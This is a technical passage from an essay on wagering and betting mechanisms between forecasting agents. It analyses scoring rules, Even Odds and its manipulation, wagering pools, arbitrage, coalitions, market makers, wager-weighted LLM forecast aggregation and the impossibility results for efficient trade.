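Lambert and colleagues prove that the Brier score is also the only scoring rule that always gives a better expected score to the forecast closer to the true probability. Suppose the true probability of punctual delivery is 0.72. A's estimate is closer, off by 0.18 compared with 0.22 for B, so A wins money from B on average in a Brier swap. In a logarithmic swap, A loses money on average because it pays about 0.73 for claims worth 0.72.

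Another problem with the logarithmic score is that an agent that reported 1 and turned out to be wrong would owe an infinite amount, which no ceiling could cover. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* has to exclude the logarithmic score from its contests because it is unbounded. The agents could cap the loss at ln 99, or about 4.6, by allowing only reports between 0.01 and 0.99. They would then have to shrink all the payments to bring that loss down to the ceiling.

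| | Brier swap, ceiling of 1 | Logarithmic swap, no ceiling | Logarithmic swap, ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Claims | 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.48 |
| A's stake | 0.56 | 1.61 | 0.35 |
| B's stake | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| A's subjective gain | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| B's subjective gain | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

When both swaps have the same ceiling, A and B both do better with the Brier score, because the logarithmic version reserves most of the ceiling for extreme disagreements that these two agents don't have.

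The logarithmic score heavily penalizes near-certain claims that turn out wrong, which the Brier score doesn't. A commenter on *Even Odds* complained that the rule barely punishes someone who says 99.999% when they should say 99%. If Bob bets against Ann's 30% under Even Odds, he stakes 0.89*d* if he reports 99% and 0.91*d* if he reports 99.999%. In a logarithmic swap without a ceiling, his stake would rise from 4.2 to 11.2. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar point about judging forecasts, saying that log loss gives extra weight to decisions in which one kind of error does far more harm than the other. For this reason, agents betting on rare disasters might accept smaller bets and unequal gains.

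### Stakes that shrink as beliefs converge

Because Even Odds is strategy-proof, A and B bet much less than they are willing to. If they fixed the midpoint price and traded until A reached its ceiling, each would expect to gain 0.286*d*. Under Even Odds each expects 0.16*d*, and the relative shortfall grows quickly as the credences get closer. The table keeps A's credence at 0.9 and uses a ceiling of 1.

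| B's credence | A's stake | B's stake | Gain for each, Even Odds | Gain for each, midpoint bet up to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.286 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.059 |

When B's credence is 0.8, the agents collect only 17% of the available gain. B's credence also limits its stake. At a credence of 0.5, B can stake at most a quarter of the ceiling, however sure A is.

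Even Odds can produce smaller bets than people expect. In the example that opens Garrabrant's post, two friends with $25 each assign a claim probabilities of 99% and 67%, and they bet a total of $16. A commenter who used the rule in an online betting thread reported that two prominent users refused to use it again because their bet was much smaller than they expected. He then changed the rule so that the maximum each person declared was the most they could lose given their own probability, instead of the most anyone could lose.

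This change removes the agents' incentive to report honestly. If A honestly reports 0.9, it can lose at most 0.81*d*, so for a declared maximum of 1 the scale rises to 1/0.81, and A's gain is 0.198. If A instead reports 0.72, it appears to have less to lose, so the scale rises to 1/0.52 and A's gain is 0.246, assuming the program uses the smaller of the two agents' scales.

The agents can legitimately recover some of the lost gains if they know roughly where their credences lie. In the comments, Garrabrant thought he could prove that no rule gives both sides more "without knowing something about their probabilities ahead of time". Suppose the agents know before reporting that both credences are in the range from 0.5 to 0.9. They can then place all their small bets in that range. With the same ceiling of 1, they can trade 1.43 claims instead of 0.80, and each gains 0.286, the same as in the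 full midpoint bet. Honest reporting is still best because the distribution of claims doesn't depend on the reports. But if the range is wrong, they may trade less than under Even Odds, or not at all.

### Agents that care about risk

Under Even Odds, an agent that wants to maximise expected money does best by reporting honestly. A Kelly bettor whose entire wealth equals the ceiling would do better to shade its report. If B is honest, A's expected growth is 0.112 when it honestly reports 0.9 and 0.122 when it reports about 0.81, because the lower report reduces a stake that is larger than a Kelly bettor wants. The incentive to shade mostly disappears when the ceiling is a small part of the agent's wealth.

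The agents could avoid this problem by betting for chances at a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* describes a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning depends on how its score compares with the others'. For two agents using the Brier score, each agent's chance is one half plus half the difference between its score and the other's. Suppose A and B each put 1 into a pot, and A wins the pot with a probability of 62% if the event happens and 22% if it doesn't. Based on its own credence, each agent puts its chance of winning at 58%. Each agent either wins the whole pot or gets nothing, so whatever its attitude to risk, it wants the best chance of winning, and it gets that by reporting its credence honestly.

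Each agent's expected profit is still 0.16. But A now has a 42% chance of losing its entire stake of 1, compared with a 10% chance of losing 0.56 in the ordinary version. A cautious agent would report honestly if it took part, but it would probably decline.

### Rescaling the bet afterwards

Even Odds protects against lying by making a liar's bet small, but this protection fails if the agents can enlarge the bet later. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*, published in July 2025, returns to Artem and Baani, who put the chance of rain at 80% and 60% and agree on a ceiling of $10. If the bet can't be enlarged, Artem does better by being honest. Reporting 80%, he stakes $2.80 to win $1.20 and expects to gain $0.40. If he reports 65% instead, he stakes about $0.63 to win $0.38 and expects to gain about $0.18.

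Artem then remarks that the amounts are ridiculously low and suggests multiplying everything by ten. His expected gain rises to $1.75. Baani has no obvious reason to object, since by her own credence the bet is favourable and ten times as much of it is better still. Artem doesn't even have to risk more than he would have honestly. Multiplying by 4.48 brings his stake back to $2.80 and gives him an expected gain of $0.78, while Baani expects $0.11 instead of the $0.40 she would have had from an honest Artem. (The post gives the multiplier as 7.37, apparently because it divides by Baani's stake instead of Artem's.)

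A commenter on *Even Odds* asked why the rule shouldn't do this automatically, by setting only the ratio of the stakes and then scaling them up until someone reaches their ceiling. He answered his own question with an example using credences of 50% and 90%, which showed that scaling can reward lying. If B falsely reports 0.8, B's gain falls from 0.16 to 0.07 under Even Odds but rises from 0.286 to 0.41 with automatic scaling.

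The defence is to fix the ceiling first and accept whatever stakes the formula returns. People may feel silly betting 63 cents, but this is easy for software. Both agents can authorise a program to carry out the computed bet and reject any amendment. However, the program can't block a separate contract on the same event, so the agents could still bet ten times as much that way.

### Choosing the ceiling late

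A can get the same result without rescaling if it learns B's credence before they agree on the ceiling. Suppose they were planning to use a ceiling of 1. A learns that B's credence is 0.5, suggests a ceiling of 5, and then reports 0.6. A stakes 0.55, slightly less than the 0.56 it would have staked by reporting honestly with the lower ceiling, and its gain rises from 0.16 to 0.35. B's gain falls from 0.16 to 0.05. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* points out that a rough guess at B's credence is often enough.

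With a ceiling of 5, though, A would have expected to gain even more by reporting honestly. It would have staked 2.80 and expected to gain 0.80. The trick appeals only to an agent that can't or won't risk 2.80 and names a high ceiling knowing that its report will keep the stake low. When the cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out that the rule isn't strategy-proof if people can lie about their maximum bets, Garrabrant agreed. Elsewhere in the comments on *Even Odds*, he suggested using the lower of the two ceilings and requiring both sides to have the money. An agent then does best by naming the highest ceiling it can fund and reporting honestly.

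*Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) relies on a similar condition. In its mechanism, agents report their budgets as well as their forecasts, and it has to be assumed that they can understate their budgets but not overstate them. A program can enforce this by requiring each agent to name a ceiling and deposit that much money before either reports a credence. Once the ceiling is fixed and funded, it no longer matters much if A finds out what B believes, because A does best by reporting honestly whatever B reports.

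A deposit shows that A has 5 to lose, but not that A is willing to stake 2.80 of it. If A's owner has privately told it to risk no more than 0.56, A will still prefer to shade its report. The 2025 post recommends using the same ceiling for every bet, about four times the amount you would normally like to win or lose. Because the ceiling is then not negotiated, neither side can adjust it to suit a particular opponent.

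### Betting again with the money left over

Wei Dai raised a more difficult problem in the same comments. The rule discourages lying by leaving some potential profit uncollected, but the agents still have money they could bet to collect it. After an honest Even Odds bet with a ceiling of 1, A has 0.44 left and B has 0.76, and both know they still disagree. They therefore have good reason to bet again, and if they expect to, their incentives in the first bet change.

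Suppose the agents will trade again at the same price until A has staked its whole 1. If A is honest, it gains 0.286 from the two bets together. If it reports 0.6 in the first bet, it gains only 0.07 from that bet but sets the price of the second at 0.55. It then stakes its remaining 0.89 at that price, for a total gain of 0.64. Together, the two bets are equivalent to the midpoint rule and reward lying by the same amount.

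Using Even Odds again for the second bet greatly reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose both agents will be honest in the second bet and use A's remaining money as the ceiling. A then gains 0.230 in total if it is also honest in the first bet, but 0.248 if it reports 0.78 there instead. The lie costs A a little at first but leaves it with more money for the second bet. Prediction markets have a related problem. Lambert and colleagues note that traders who can act more than once may delay revealing what they know or spread false beliefs.

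Wei Dai guessed that a truly strategy-proof design would need a more explicit cost, such as a fee paid to a third party and based on the stated probabilities. The fee would leave the pair, so the rule would no longer be budget-balanced. Another reader thought Garrabrant had already addressed the problem, because at the end of his story a third person takes the money from the table and says, "You wait." Garrabrant replied that he hadn't meant anything by it, and that the friends had put in only $16 of their $50 anyway.

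A program could go further than the third person in the story and hold both full deposits until the outcome is known, including the part that isn't at stake. A's first report would then not affect how much money A had for later bets. The drawback is that money not at stake is also locked up, such as A's 0.44 in the example.

The program would also have to keep the terms secret. If A reported 0.90 and sees that the price is 0.70, it can work out that B reported 0.50, and either agent can use what it learns in the next negotiation. The program could reveal the stakes only when it pays out, since the deposits already cover every possible result. This wouldn't work for the delivery clause, because both firms have to know the surcharge and the penalty, which are terms of their contract. The program also can't stop the agents' owners from betting with each other elsewhere, using money it doesn't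 hold.

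## Wagering pools and scoring-rule markets

Swapping scores works for two agents, but a supplier's agent may face several buyers or a market of forecasters. Each pair could arrange its own bet, with its own ceiling and deposits, or all the agents could put their money in one pool and split it by formula. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) proposed a formula that rewards honest reports.

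### Scoring each agent against the average

Each agent first deposits a wager, the most it can lose, and then reports a credence. After the outcome is known, the agent receives its wager back, plus or minus

*w*<sub>i</sub> × (*s*<sub>i</sub> − *S*),

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is its wager, *s*<sub>i</sub> is its score, and *S* is the average of all the agents' scores, weighted by their wagers. The score must be proper and lie between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score. Agents that beat the average take money from those that fall short of it, and the gains and losses sum to zero.

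If A and B each wager 1, the average is halfway between their scores, so A receives half the difference between its score and B's. This is the Even Odds bet with *d* equal to half the wager. A wins 0.12 if the event happens and loses 0.28 if it doesn't, and each agent's subjective gain is 0.08.

A larger pool works as if every pair of agents had made an Even Odds bet, with *d* equal to the product of the two agents' wagers divided by the total wagered in the pool. If agent C joins with a credence of 0.7 and also wagers 1, each pair has a bet with *d* equal to one third.

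| Agent | Credence | Result if the event happens | Result if it doesn't | Subjective gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.107 | −0.293 | 0.067 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.133 | +0.267 | 0.067 |
| C | 0.7 | +0.027 | +0.027 | 0.027 |

A and B each expect less than before because part of their wager now goes into a bet with C, who disagrees with them less.

Lambert and colleagues proved that, among rules with smooth payouts, only this family is budget-balanced, treats agents alike, makes honesty strictly best, is immune to false identities, and has a property they call normality. Normality means that if one agent changes its report in a way that raises its own expected payoff, no other agent's expected payoff rises under the same credence. The proof also implies that no agent can win more than it wagered, whereas racetrack bettors sometimes win fifty times their stake.

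The amounts at risk are small too. Any agent that reports something other than 0 or 1 is certain to get part of its wager back. Lambert and colleagues suggest flipping a coin to raise the stakes. On heads the pool uses the usual score, and on tails it gives a score of 1 to every agent whose report was on the correct side of 50% and 0 to the rest. An agent can then lose nearly its whole wager in a large pool, and honesty is still strictly best because the heads score rewards it. This is compatible with the uniqueness result, which concerns deterministic rules, as *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) specifies.

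Another option is to divide the whole pot in proportion to each agent's wager times its score. Returns then have no upper limit, but an agent can gain by lying, because its report affects the total that everyone's share depends on. The incentive to lie shrinks as the pool grows.

### A certain profit for the agent in the middle

C gains 0.027 in the table whatever happens. In the pairwise bets, it buys 0.133 claims from B at an average price of 0.60 and sells the same number to A at 0.80, so it ends up with no claims and keeps the difference.

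C can do this without believing 0.7 or having any belief about the outcome. With A at 0.9 and B at 0.5, any report between about 0.64 and 0.73 guarantees C a profit. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) derives this range for every smooth proper score. It also shows that arbitrage is possible under any rule that satisfies a slightly different form of normality, changes payouts continuously with the reports, and never charges anyone when all the reports agree.

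C still expects more profit from reporting honestly. If it believed 0.9, it would expect to make 0.053 by reporting 0.9, whereas a report in the middle would guarantee it only 0.027. If the reports are sealed, C also can't see where the middle is, though it might guess well enough.

To remove the free profit, Chen and colleagues compare each agent's score with the score that the others' average report would have earned, instead of with the average of their scores. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, this comparison is harder to beat. If the event happens, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.25, which average 0.13, but their average report of 0.7 would have scored 0.09. C also reported 0.7, so it now gets nothing. A and B each expect to gain 0.06 instead of 0.067. Together, the agents lose 0.04 to whoever runs the pool, whether or not the event happens.

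If only A and B take part, the two rules give identical payouts. With more agents, the new rule amounts to a fee on disagreement, which suits an operator that wants revenue. Chen and colleagues have in mind an online advertising exchange where data companies bet, within milliseconds, on how a user will respond to competing ads. They also describe a version that charges no fee when every agent gave the actual outcome a probability above one half.

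The new rule no longer satisfies normality, with odd results. Under normality, an agent expects to do worse when a rival adopts its opinion. In one of the paper's examples, three agents with equal wagers report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the agent reporting 0.4 gains nothing. If the first agent changes its report to 0.4, the middle agent expects a profit.

### False identities and coalitions

A program can open a second account much more easily than a person can, but doing so achieves nothing in the original pool. If A splits its wager between two accounts that both report 0.9, their combined payout is the same as a single account's, whatever the outcome. This is because the size of each pairwise bet is proportional to A's wager, so the bets from two half wagers add up to those from the whole.

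Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, which compares each agent's score with the others' average but has no wagers, lacks this protection. When A, B and C take part, A expects 0.10 if it enters once and 0.133 if it enters twice, because the second account lets it make extra bets with B and C.

Under the no-arbitrage rule, A expects to gain less if it splits its wager between accounts. Suppose A and B wager 1 each, and A divides its wager equally between two accounts. Each of A's accounts then has to beat an average that includes the other, so A's total expected gain falls from 0.08 to 0.053, and the operator keeps the difference. Agents with similar credences therefore have a reason to merge. For example, two owners who each wager 0.5 at a credence of 0.9 would gain more by entering as one.

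None of these rules prevents agents that disagree from coordinating their reports. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) shows that members of a coalition can guarantee themselves a higher total payout by all reporting the same number. If A and B secretly agree to report 0.7 in the pool with C, their combined payout rises by 0.027 whatever C reports and whatever the outcome. If C reports 0.7, this gain equals the profit C would have made as middleman.

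The right number to report is the arithmetic mean of the members' credences under the Brier score, and the probability corresponding to the geometric mean of their odds under the logarithmic score. Under the Brier score, the extra payout from cooperating grows with the square of the difference between two members' credences, so members at 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as members at 0.4 and 0.6.

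Lambert and colleagues' claim that their pool also rewards honesty by groups holds for a group whose members share a credence, but A and B don't. The members needn't know they are in a coalition. Chun and Shachter point out that a web portal could collect its users' honest reports, submit a single number for all of them, pay each user what an honest report would have earned, and keep the rest. A company that runs thousands of agents for different owners could do the same.

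The no-arbitrage rule makes collusion more profitable. With A, B and C in the pool, A and B can avoid the operator's fee by both reporting 0.7, which saves them 0.04 in total. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that payments to a group of experts can reward honesty without letting a coalition guarantee itself a larger total payment by coordinating its reports.

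### A bet as a division of goods

If A and B each put 1 into a pool, their 2 can pay for two claims on the event and two claims against it, since only one kind will pay out. The rule then has to divide these four claims between them. In the weighted-score pool, A receives 1.12 claims on the event and 0.72 against it, while B receives 0.88 and 1.28. A values its claims at

0.9 × 1.12 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 1.08,

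which is its wager of 1 plus its subjective gain of 0.08.

Freeman, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan prove in *An Equivalence Between Wagering and Fair-Division Mechanisms* that any rule for dividing goods such as land or computing time can become a betting rule in this way, and vice versa, as long as the betting rule never needs a subsidy. An agent's credences correspond to how much a person values each good, and its wager to the share that person is entitled to. An agent is willing to bet if it gets at least its fair share by its own valuation. A and B both value the whole set of claims at 2, so each needs claims worth at least 1.

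The equivalence lets researchers borrow rules from either field. Freeman and colleagues compare seven.

Market equilibrium is the parimutuel rule from the section on Nash bargaining, under which B gained nothing. Freeman and Pennock proved that no other rule combines Pareto optimality, willing participants, budget balance, equal treatment, immunity to false identities, and freedom from envy.

The double clinching auction, which works only for two outcomes, first sets the number of claims to issue and then sells them at a rising price. An agent "clinches" claims when the other agents' demand is too small to take all the claims on sale. The price it pays depends on when the others drop out, so it can't lower that price by understating its own credence.

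Strong demand matching uses the lowest prices at which each agent can spend its entire wager on just one kind of claim. Suppose B's credence were 0.6. At equal prices, both agents would want claims on the event, so the price of those claims rises until B is equally willing to bet on the event or against it. A gets 1.33 of the two claims on the event, B gets both claims against it, and the operator keeps the rest. B wagers 1 for claims it values at only 0.8, so it would expect to do better by staying out.

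Two more rules come from research on fair division. Constrained serial dictatorship gives each agent the average of what it would get if the agents took turns choosing goods, taken over all possible orders. The only information it requires is which outcome each agent thinks is more likely. Partial allocation starts from the market equilibrium and reduces each agent's share according to how much its presence harms the others.

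| Rule | Envy-free | Pareto optimal | All agents willing | Honesty | Value per dollar wagered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not best | Not simulated |
| Weighted score | Yes | No | Yes | Strictly best | 1.09 |
| No-arbitrage | No | No | Yes | Strictly best | 1.05 |
| Double clinching | If wagers are equal | No | Yes | Weakly best | 1.33 |
| Serial dictatorship | No | No | Yes | Weakly best | 1.17 |
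| Partial allocation | If wagers are equal | Among agents only | No | Weakly best | 0.49 |
| Strong demand matching | Yes | Among agents only | No | Weakly best | 1.33 |

"Weakly best" means lying never helps but may not hurt. "Among agents only" means the agents have no worthwhile trades left with each other, although the operator may have kept claims they would have liked. Envy here takes wager size into account. In one example of the double clinching auction, two agents who both have credence 0.81 wager $2 and $1. The larger bettor gets 1.33 claims per dollar and the smaller one 1.25, so the smaller has reason to envy the larger.

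The last column comes from simulations using data from an online contest in which 64 to 1,574 people gave probabilities for each of 1,643 American football games. Freeman and colleagues gave everyone the same wager and calculated what the resulting claims were worth to their holders. In the weighted-score pool, the average bettor valued their claims at 9% more than their wager. A and B get 8% in the same pool, but would get 40% if A took all the claims on the event and B all the claims against it.

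The double clinching auction and strong demand matching created over three times as much expected profit as the weighted-score pool. Strong demand matching left about 4% of bettors slightly worse off by their own credences, while partial allocation did the same to nearly all bettors. In smaller groups of 5 to 50 bettors with unequal wagers, strong demand matching clearly did best, but more of its bettors would have preferred not to take part.

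The profits of the last three rules and the double clinching auction depend on a weaker reward for honesty. That reward may be enough for software that reports truthfully by default. But if forming a careful estimate takes effort, an agent that loses nothing by reporting a rough one has no reason to make that effort, so the strict rules are better.

### A market maker that pays for scores

A pool needs everyone to report at once. Agents that arrive at different times can instead trade with a market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts trades in either direction. Someone has to fund the market maker. A pool can also take outside funding. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes a pool in which a client adds money to the wagers and the forecasters share the whole sum. But a market maker can pay for each improvement in the forecast as it arrives.

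The economist Robin Hanson designed a market of this kind. Chun and Shachter summarise its payments: each trader receives the score of its own report minus the score of the report before it. Most versions use the logarithmic score and let traders buy and sell claims instead of stating probabilities. If the market maker has sold *q* more claims on the event than it has bought, it calculates a cost function

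*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(1 + e<sup>*q*/*b*</sup>),

and charges a trader the difference between *C* after the trade and *C* before it. The price of the next tiny fraction of a claim is the slope of this function,

*p* = e<sup>*q*/*b*</sup>/(1 + e<sup>*q*/*b*</sup>).

The price starts at 0.5 and rises as traders buy. The constant *b* sets how much trading it takes to move it.

A buys until the price reaches 0.9. It pays *b* ln 5, or 1.61*b*, for *b* ln 9, or 2.20*b* claims. B then finds the price too high and sells until it is back at 0.5.

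| | Claims bought | Amount paid | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.20*b* | 1.61*b* | 0.59*b* | −1.61*b* |
| B, from 0.9 to 0.5 | −2.20*b* | −1.61*b* | −0.59*b* | 1.61*b* |
| Market maker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The market maker has bought back every claim it sold, for the same amount, so its subsidy has cancelled out. In effect, A and B have bet with each other, and if *b* is 1, the terms are those of the logarithmic swap without a ceiling. They didn't have to meet, agree on anything, or know of each other.

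Without B, the market maker would have paid A 0.59*b* if the event happened. The market maker's loss depends only on the first and last prices, because each trader's payment cancels part of the one before. If the event happens and the last price is *p*, it loses *b* ln(*p*/0.5). The loss is at most *b* ln 2, or about 0.69*b*, whether or not the event happens. A sponsor willing to lose at most $1,000 can set *b* at about 1,443. At that setting, A would need $2,322 to move the price to 0.9, so a sponsor that wants poorer agents to be able to move the price to match their beliefs has to choose a smaller *b*.

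### Who trades first

Unlike in a pool, the order of reports can matter a great deal in this market. If B arrives first in the example, the price is already 0.5, so B has no reason to trade and gains nothing. A then moves the price to 0.9, for a subjective gain of 0.37*b*, the same as when A trades first. If B trades after A, B's subjective gain is 0.51*b*.

Setting the opening price at the midpoint, 0.70, doesn't solve this. Both agents want to trade at that price, but each does much better by waiting.

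| Order | A's subjective gain | B's subjective gain |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.12*b* | 0.51*b* |
| B first, then A | 0.37*b* | 0.09*b* |

The second trader starts from a price that, in its view, its rival has just moved in the wrong direction. Two programs that understood this would both wait until just before the market closed, and the result might depend on whose connection was faster. The opening price of 0.70 also raises the sponsor's maximum loss to 1.20*b*, because traders could push the price down to 0 as well as up to 1.

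The total cost of a trade depends only on the starting and ending prices, so splitting it between several accounts doesn't make it cheaper. But an agent with several accounts can trade more than once even if the rules allow each account only one trade.

Trading twice gives A a reason to mislead B if B learns from the price. Suppose the price starts at 0.5 and A trades, then B, then A again. B moves the price to halfway between its own credence of 0.5 and the current price. If A moves the price to 0.9 on its first trade, B brings it down to 0.7 and A raises it to 0.9 again, for a total subjective gain of 0.484*b*. If A first moves the price only to 0.82, it earns slightly less on that trade, but B then brings the price down to 0.66, so A buys more cheaply the second time and its total gain rises to 0.500*b*.

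If B had ignored A's price and always returned it to 0.5, A would have done best by trading honestly both times. Chen and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence of such bluffing as a reason to prefer a single sealed round.

### Language models that choose their wagers

An operator can also use wagers to decide how much attention each agent deserves. In July 2026, *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* combined forecasts from several language models this way, giving more weight to those that wagered more. The weighted-score pool isn't suited to this because a model should wager as much as it can if it expects to beat the average, and nothing otherwise.

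The paper's rule, WALLA, pays agent *i*

*w*<sub>i</sub> × (*s*<sub>i</sub> − *S*<sub>−i</sub> − *c* *w*<sub>i</sub>),

where *S*<sub>−i</sub> is a benchmark calculated only from the *other* agents' reports and wagers. The last term is a charge that grows with the square of the wager. An agent that expects to beat the benchmark by some margin does best to wager that margin divided by 2*c*. With *c* at one half, as in the experiments, A expects to beat B by 0.16 and so wagers 0.16. B also wagers 0.16, and the combined forecast is 0.70.

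This design meets three requirements beyond the usual ones. Honest reporting is best even for agents that change their beliefs after seeing others' reports. An agent's best wager measures how much better than the others it expects to be. That wager is well defined even for a poor forecast, so a model can learn when to bet without learning to forecast better. The benchmark can be the others' average score or the score of their average report. The first lets an agent whose forecast is in the middle guarantee itself a profit with a small enough wager. The second prevents this but gives up normality. Neither version is budget-balanced, and with the settings in the experiments, the operator could lose up to 0.5 per question, however many agents take part.

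The experiments used four open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one that read the model's internal state and chose a wager. In one test, several copies of a medical model answered questions about research papers, but only one randomly chosen copy received the relevant abstract. With four copies, a simple average of the forecasts was right 71.7% of the time, the wager-weighted average was right 87.0% of the time, and a central system that could read every copy's internal state reached 87.8%. With eight copies, the simple average fell to 67.2%, while the weighted average barely changed, at 87.1%.

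The gains were smaller when the four different models answered the same questions without extra information. On a set of medical exam questions, the wager-weighted forecast scored 81.2%, compared with 79.8% for the best single model and 76.5% for the simple average. On a general knowledge test it scored 86.8%, slightly below the best single model's 87.2%.

Weighting models by their confidence can favour the wrong one, though it would be simpler than using wagers. In one set of constructed forecasting problems, good evidence often moved the right answer closer to even odds, so the best-informed model looked the least sure. With four models, confidence weighting more than doubled the error of a simple average, while wagers cut that error by over 90%.

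These results show that models can learn when they know more than the others, but they don't test honesty, since no model was trying to lie. The payouts were also less encouraging than the accuracy. On the general knowledge test, all four models lost money on average, though for two of them the loss was within the margin of error. An agent's expected profit is guaranteed to be non-negative only when calculated from its own beliefs, and these models overestimated their advantage. Better calibration seems to help, since correcting one model's confidence on the medical questions halved its average loss.

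False identities could be a bigger problem for independent agents. The charge rises with the square of each wager, so splitting a wager equally between two accounts halves the total charge. Suppose A faces a large group that reports 0.5 and wagers a total of 1.6. With one account, A can expect to gain at most 0.013. With two accounts that each wager 0.14, it expects to gain 0.022. An operator using this rule would therefore need another way to check that each account belongs to a different owner.

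## Private beliefs and outcomes that the agents can influence

Of the rules covered so far, averages reward lying, Even Odds leaves part of the gain uncollected, and WALLA can cost its operator money. A better rule would keep both agents honest, need no subsidy and collect the whole gain whenever they disagree. Whether such a rule exists depends on what counts as honest and on whether the agents can change the event they are betting on, a possibility the earlier sections mostly left out.

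### One owner and one buyer

Suppose B already owns a claim on the event, and A might buy it. Neither knows the other's credence, and each considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An efficient rule gives A the claim whenever A's credence is higher.

A program could make both agents honest by charging A the credence that B reports and paying B the credence that A reports. Neither agent could then improve its own price by lying. But if A's credence is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, A pays 0.5 and B receives 0.9, so a sponsor has to add 0.4, which is the entire gain from the trade. Averaged over all possible credences, the sponsor pays 1/6 per claim on offer.

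Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the subsidy is unavoidable if the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap. Without one, no rule can make honesty each agent's best policy, attract both sides and always produce a trade when the buyer values the object more. This holds even if honesty only has to be best on average, given what an agent expects of an honest opponent, which is a weaker standard than strategy-proofness. In the example above, the smallest subsidy that works is 1/6.

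The theorem covers haggling as well as formulas. If some bargaining game achieved what the theorem rules out, a program could ask both agents for their true values and play the game for them, and they would have no reason to lie. But the theorem assumes that every value within each range is possible. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's.

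Without a subsidy, the best rule for A and B has them trade only when A's credence exceeds B's by at least 1/4. They can achieve this with a simple game in which each agent names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if A's price is higher. A does best to name two thirds of its credence plus 1/12, and B two thirds of its credence plus 1/4. With credences of 0.9 and 0.5, they name 0.683 and 0.583 and trade at 0.633. If B's credence were 0.7, it would name 0.717 and they would not trade, even though A values the claim more. On average, the agents get 84% of the possible gain.

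There are other ways around the theorem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* reviews work showing that the loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and that full efficiency is sometimes possible if an uninformed third party covers any imbalance in the payments.

### Two part-owners

In most bets neither agent starts with any claims, and either may become the buyer. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies a similar problem, in which partners own an asset together and the one who values it most should buy out the others. The paper proves that this is always possible if the shares are equal, whatever the distribution of values, and never possible if one person owns everything. With two partners whose values are uniformly distributed, it is possible as long as neither owns more than about 79%.

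A sole owner always has a reason to exaggerate what the asset is worth. A half-owner may end up either buying or selling, so exaggerating risks paying too much and understating risks selling for too little. The incentives to exaggerate and to understate therefore partly cancel, and it takes less money to get half-owners to report their valuations honestly.

With equal shares, a sealed-bid auction is enough. To bet, A and B could each submit a price per claim, and the higher bidder would buy 5,000 claims from the other at the price it bid. If each thinks the other's credence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each does best to bid two thirds of its own credence. A bids 0.60 and B bids 0.33, so A buys at 0.60. A expects to gain $1,500 and B expects to gain $500, which add up to the full $2,000 available. Even Odds, set to the same maximum, would trade only 2,000 claims. Alternatively,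 the agents could report their credences honestly to a program that multiplies each by two thirds to set the bids.

The auction is not strategy-proof, since A would name 0.34 if it knew B's bid. B must also agree to take part before it learns A's price. If B had a credence of 0.8, it would bid 0.53 and have to sell at 0.60, for an expected loss of $1,000. B would still have joined, because it expected to gain about $870 when averaging over A's possible credences. The auction avoids the impossibility result for wagering mechanisms in the first section by meeting only these weaker standards.

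### Tampering limits the stakes

The auction needs a fixed number of claims, but agents that care only about expected money would rather trade without limit. Eliaz and Spiegler (2007), in *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, found that the bet itself can limit trade. In their model, the two parties can bet only on an action that one of them chooses after learning something the other cannot verify.

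The delivery clause works this way if the supplier will learn whether the port is running normally but the buyer can check only the arrival date. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that the port is running normally, and B thinks there is a 50% chance. If the port is blocked, the supplier can still deliver on time by flying the parts in, which costs an extra $4,000. If the port is running normally, the supplier can deliver late by holding the parts back, which costs it $6,000 in storage and lost goodwill.

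Under the clause, the supplier is $10,000 better off if the parts arrive on time, so it will spend $4,000 on the flight when the port is blocked. The parts then always arrive on time, the buyer always pays the $3,000 surcharge, and the agents no longer have a bet. A buyer that badly needs the parts may welcome this, since penalty clauses exist partly to encourage such effort. But if the agents want to bet on the port, they can trade at most 4,000 claims, which cuts their combined gain from $4,000 to $1,600. If B were the more confident agent, A would sell claims and might hold the parts back, so the limit would be 6,000.

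Eliaz and Spiegler proved that this problem is equivalent to a partnership problem. A can buy up to 4,000 claims or sell up to 6,000, as if the agents jointly owned 10,000 claims, 6,000 of them A's and 4,000 B's. The more confident agent should then buy out the other. The costs of tampering therefore determine the ownership shares, which determine whether an honest, efficient rule exists.

| Cost of flying parts in | Cost of holding parts back | A's share | Efficient betting with uniform credences? |
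|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% | Yes, and with any other distribution |
| $4,000 | $6,000 | 60% | Yes, but the simple auction fails |
| $1,000 | $9,000 | 90% | No |
| $0 | $10,000 | 100% | No, nor with any other distribution |

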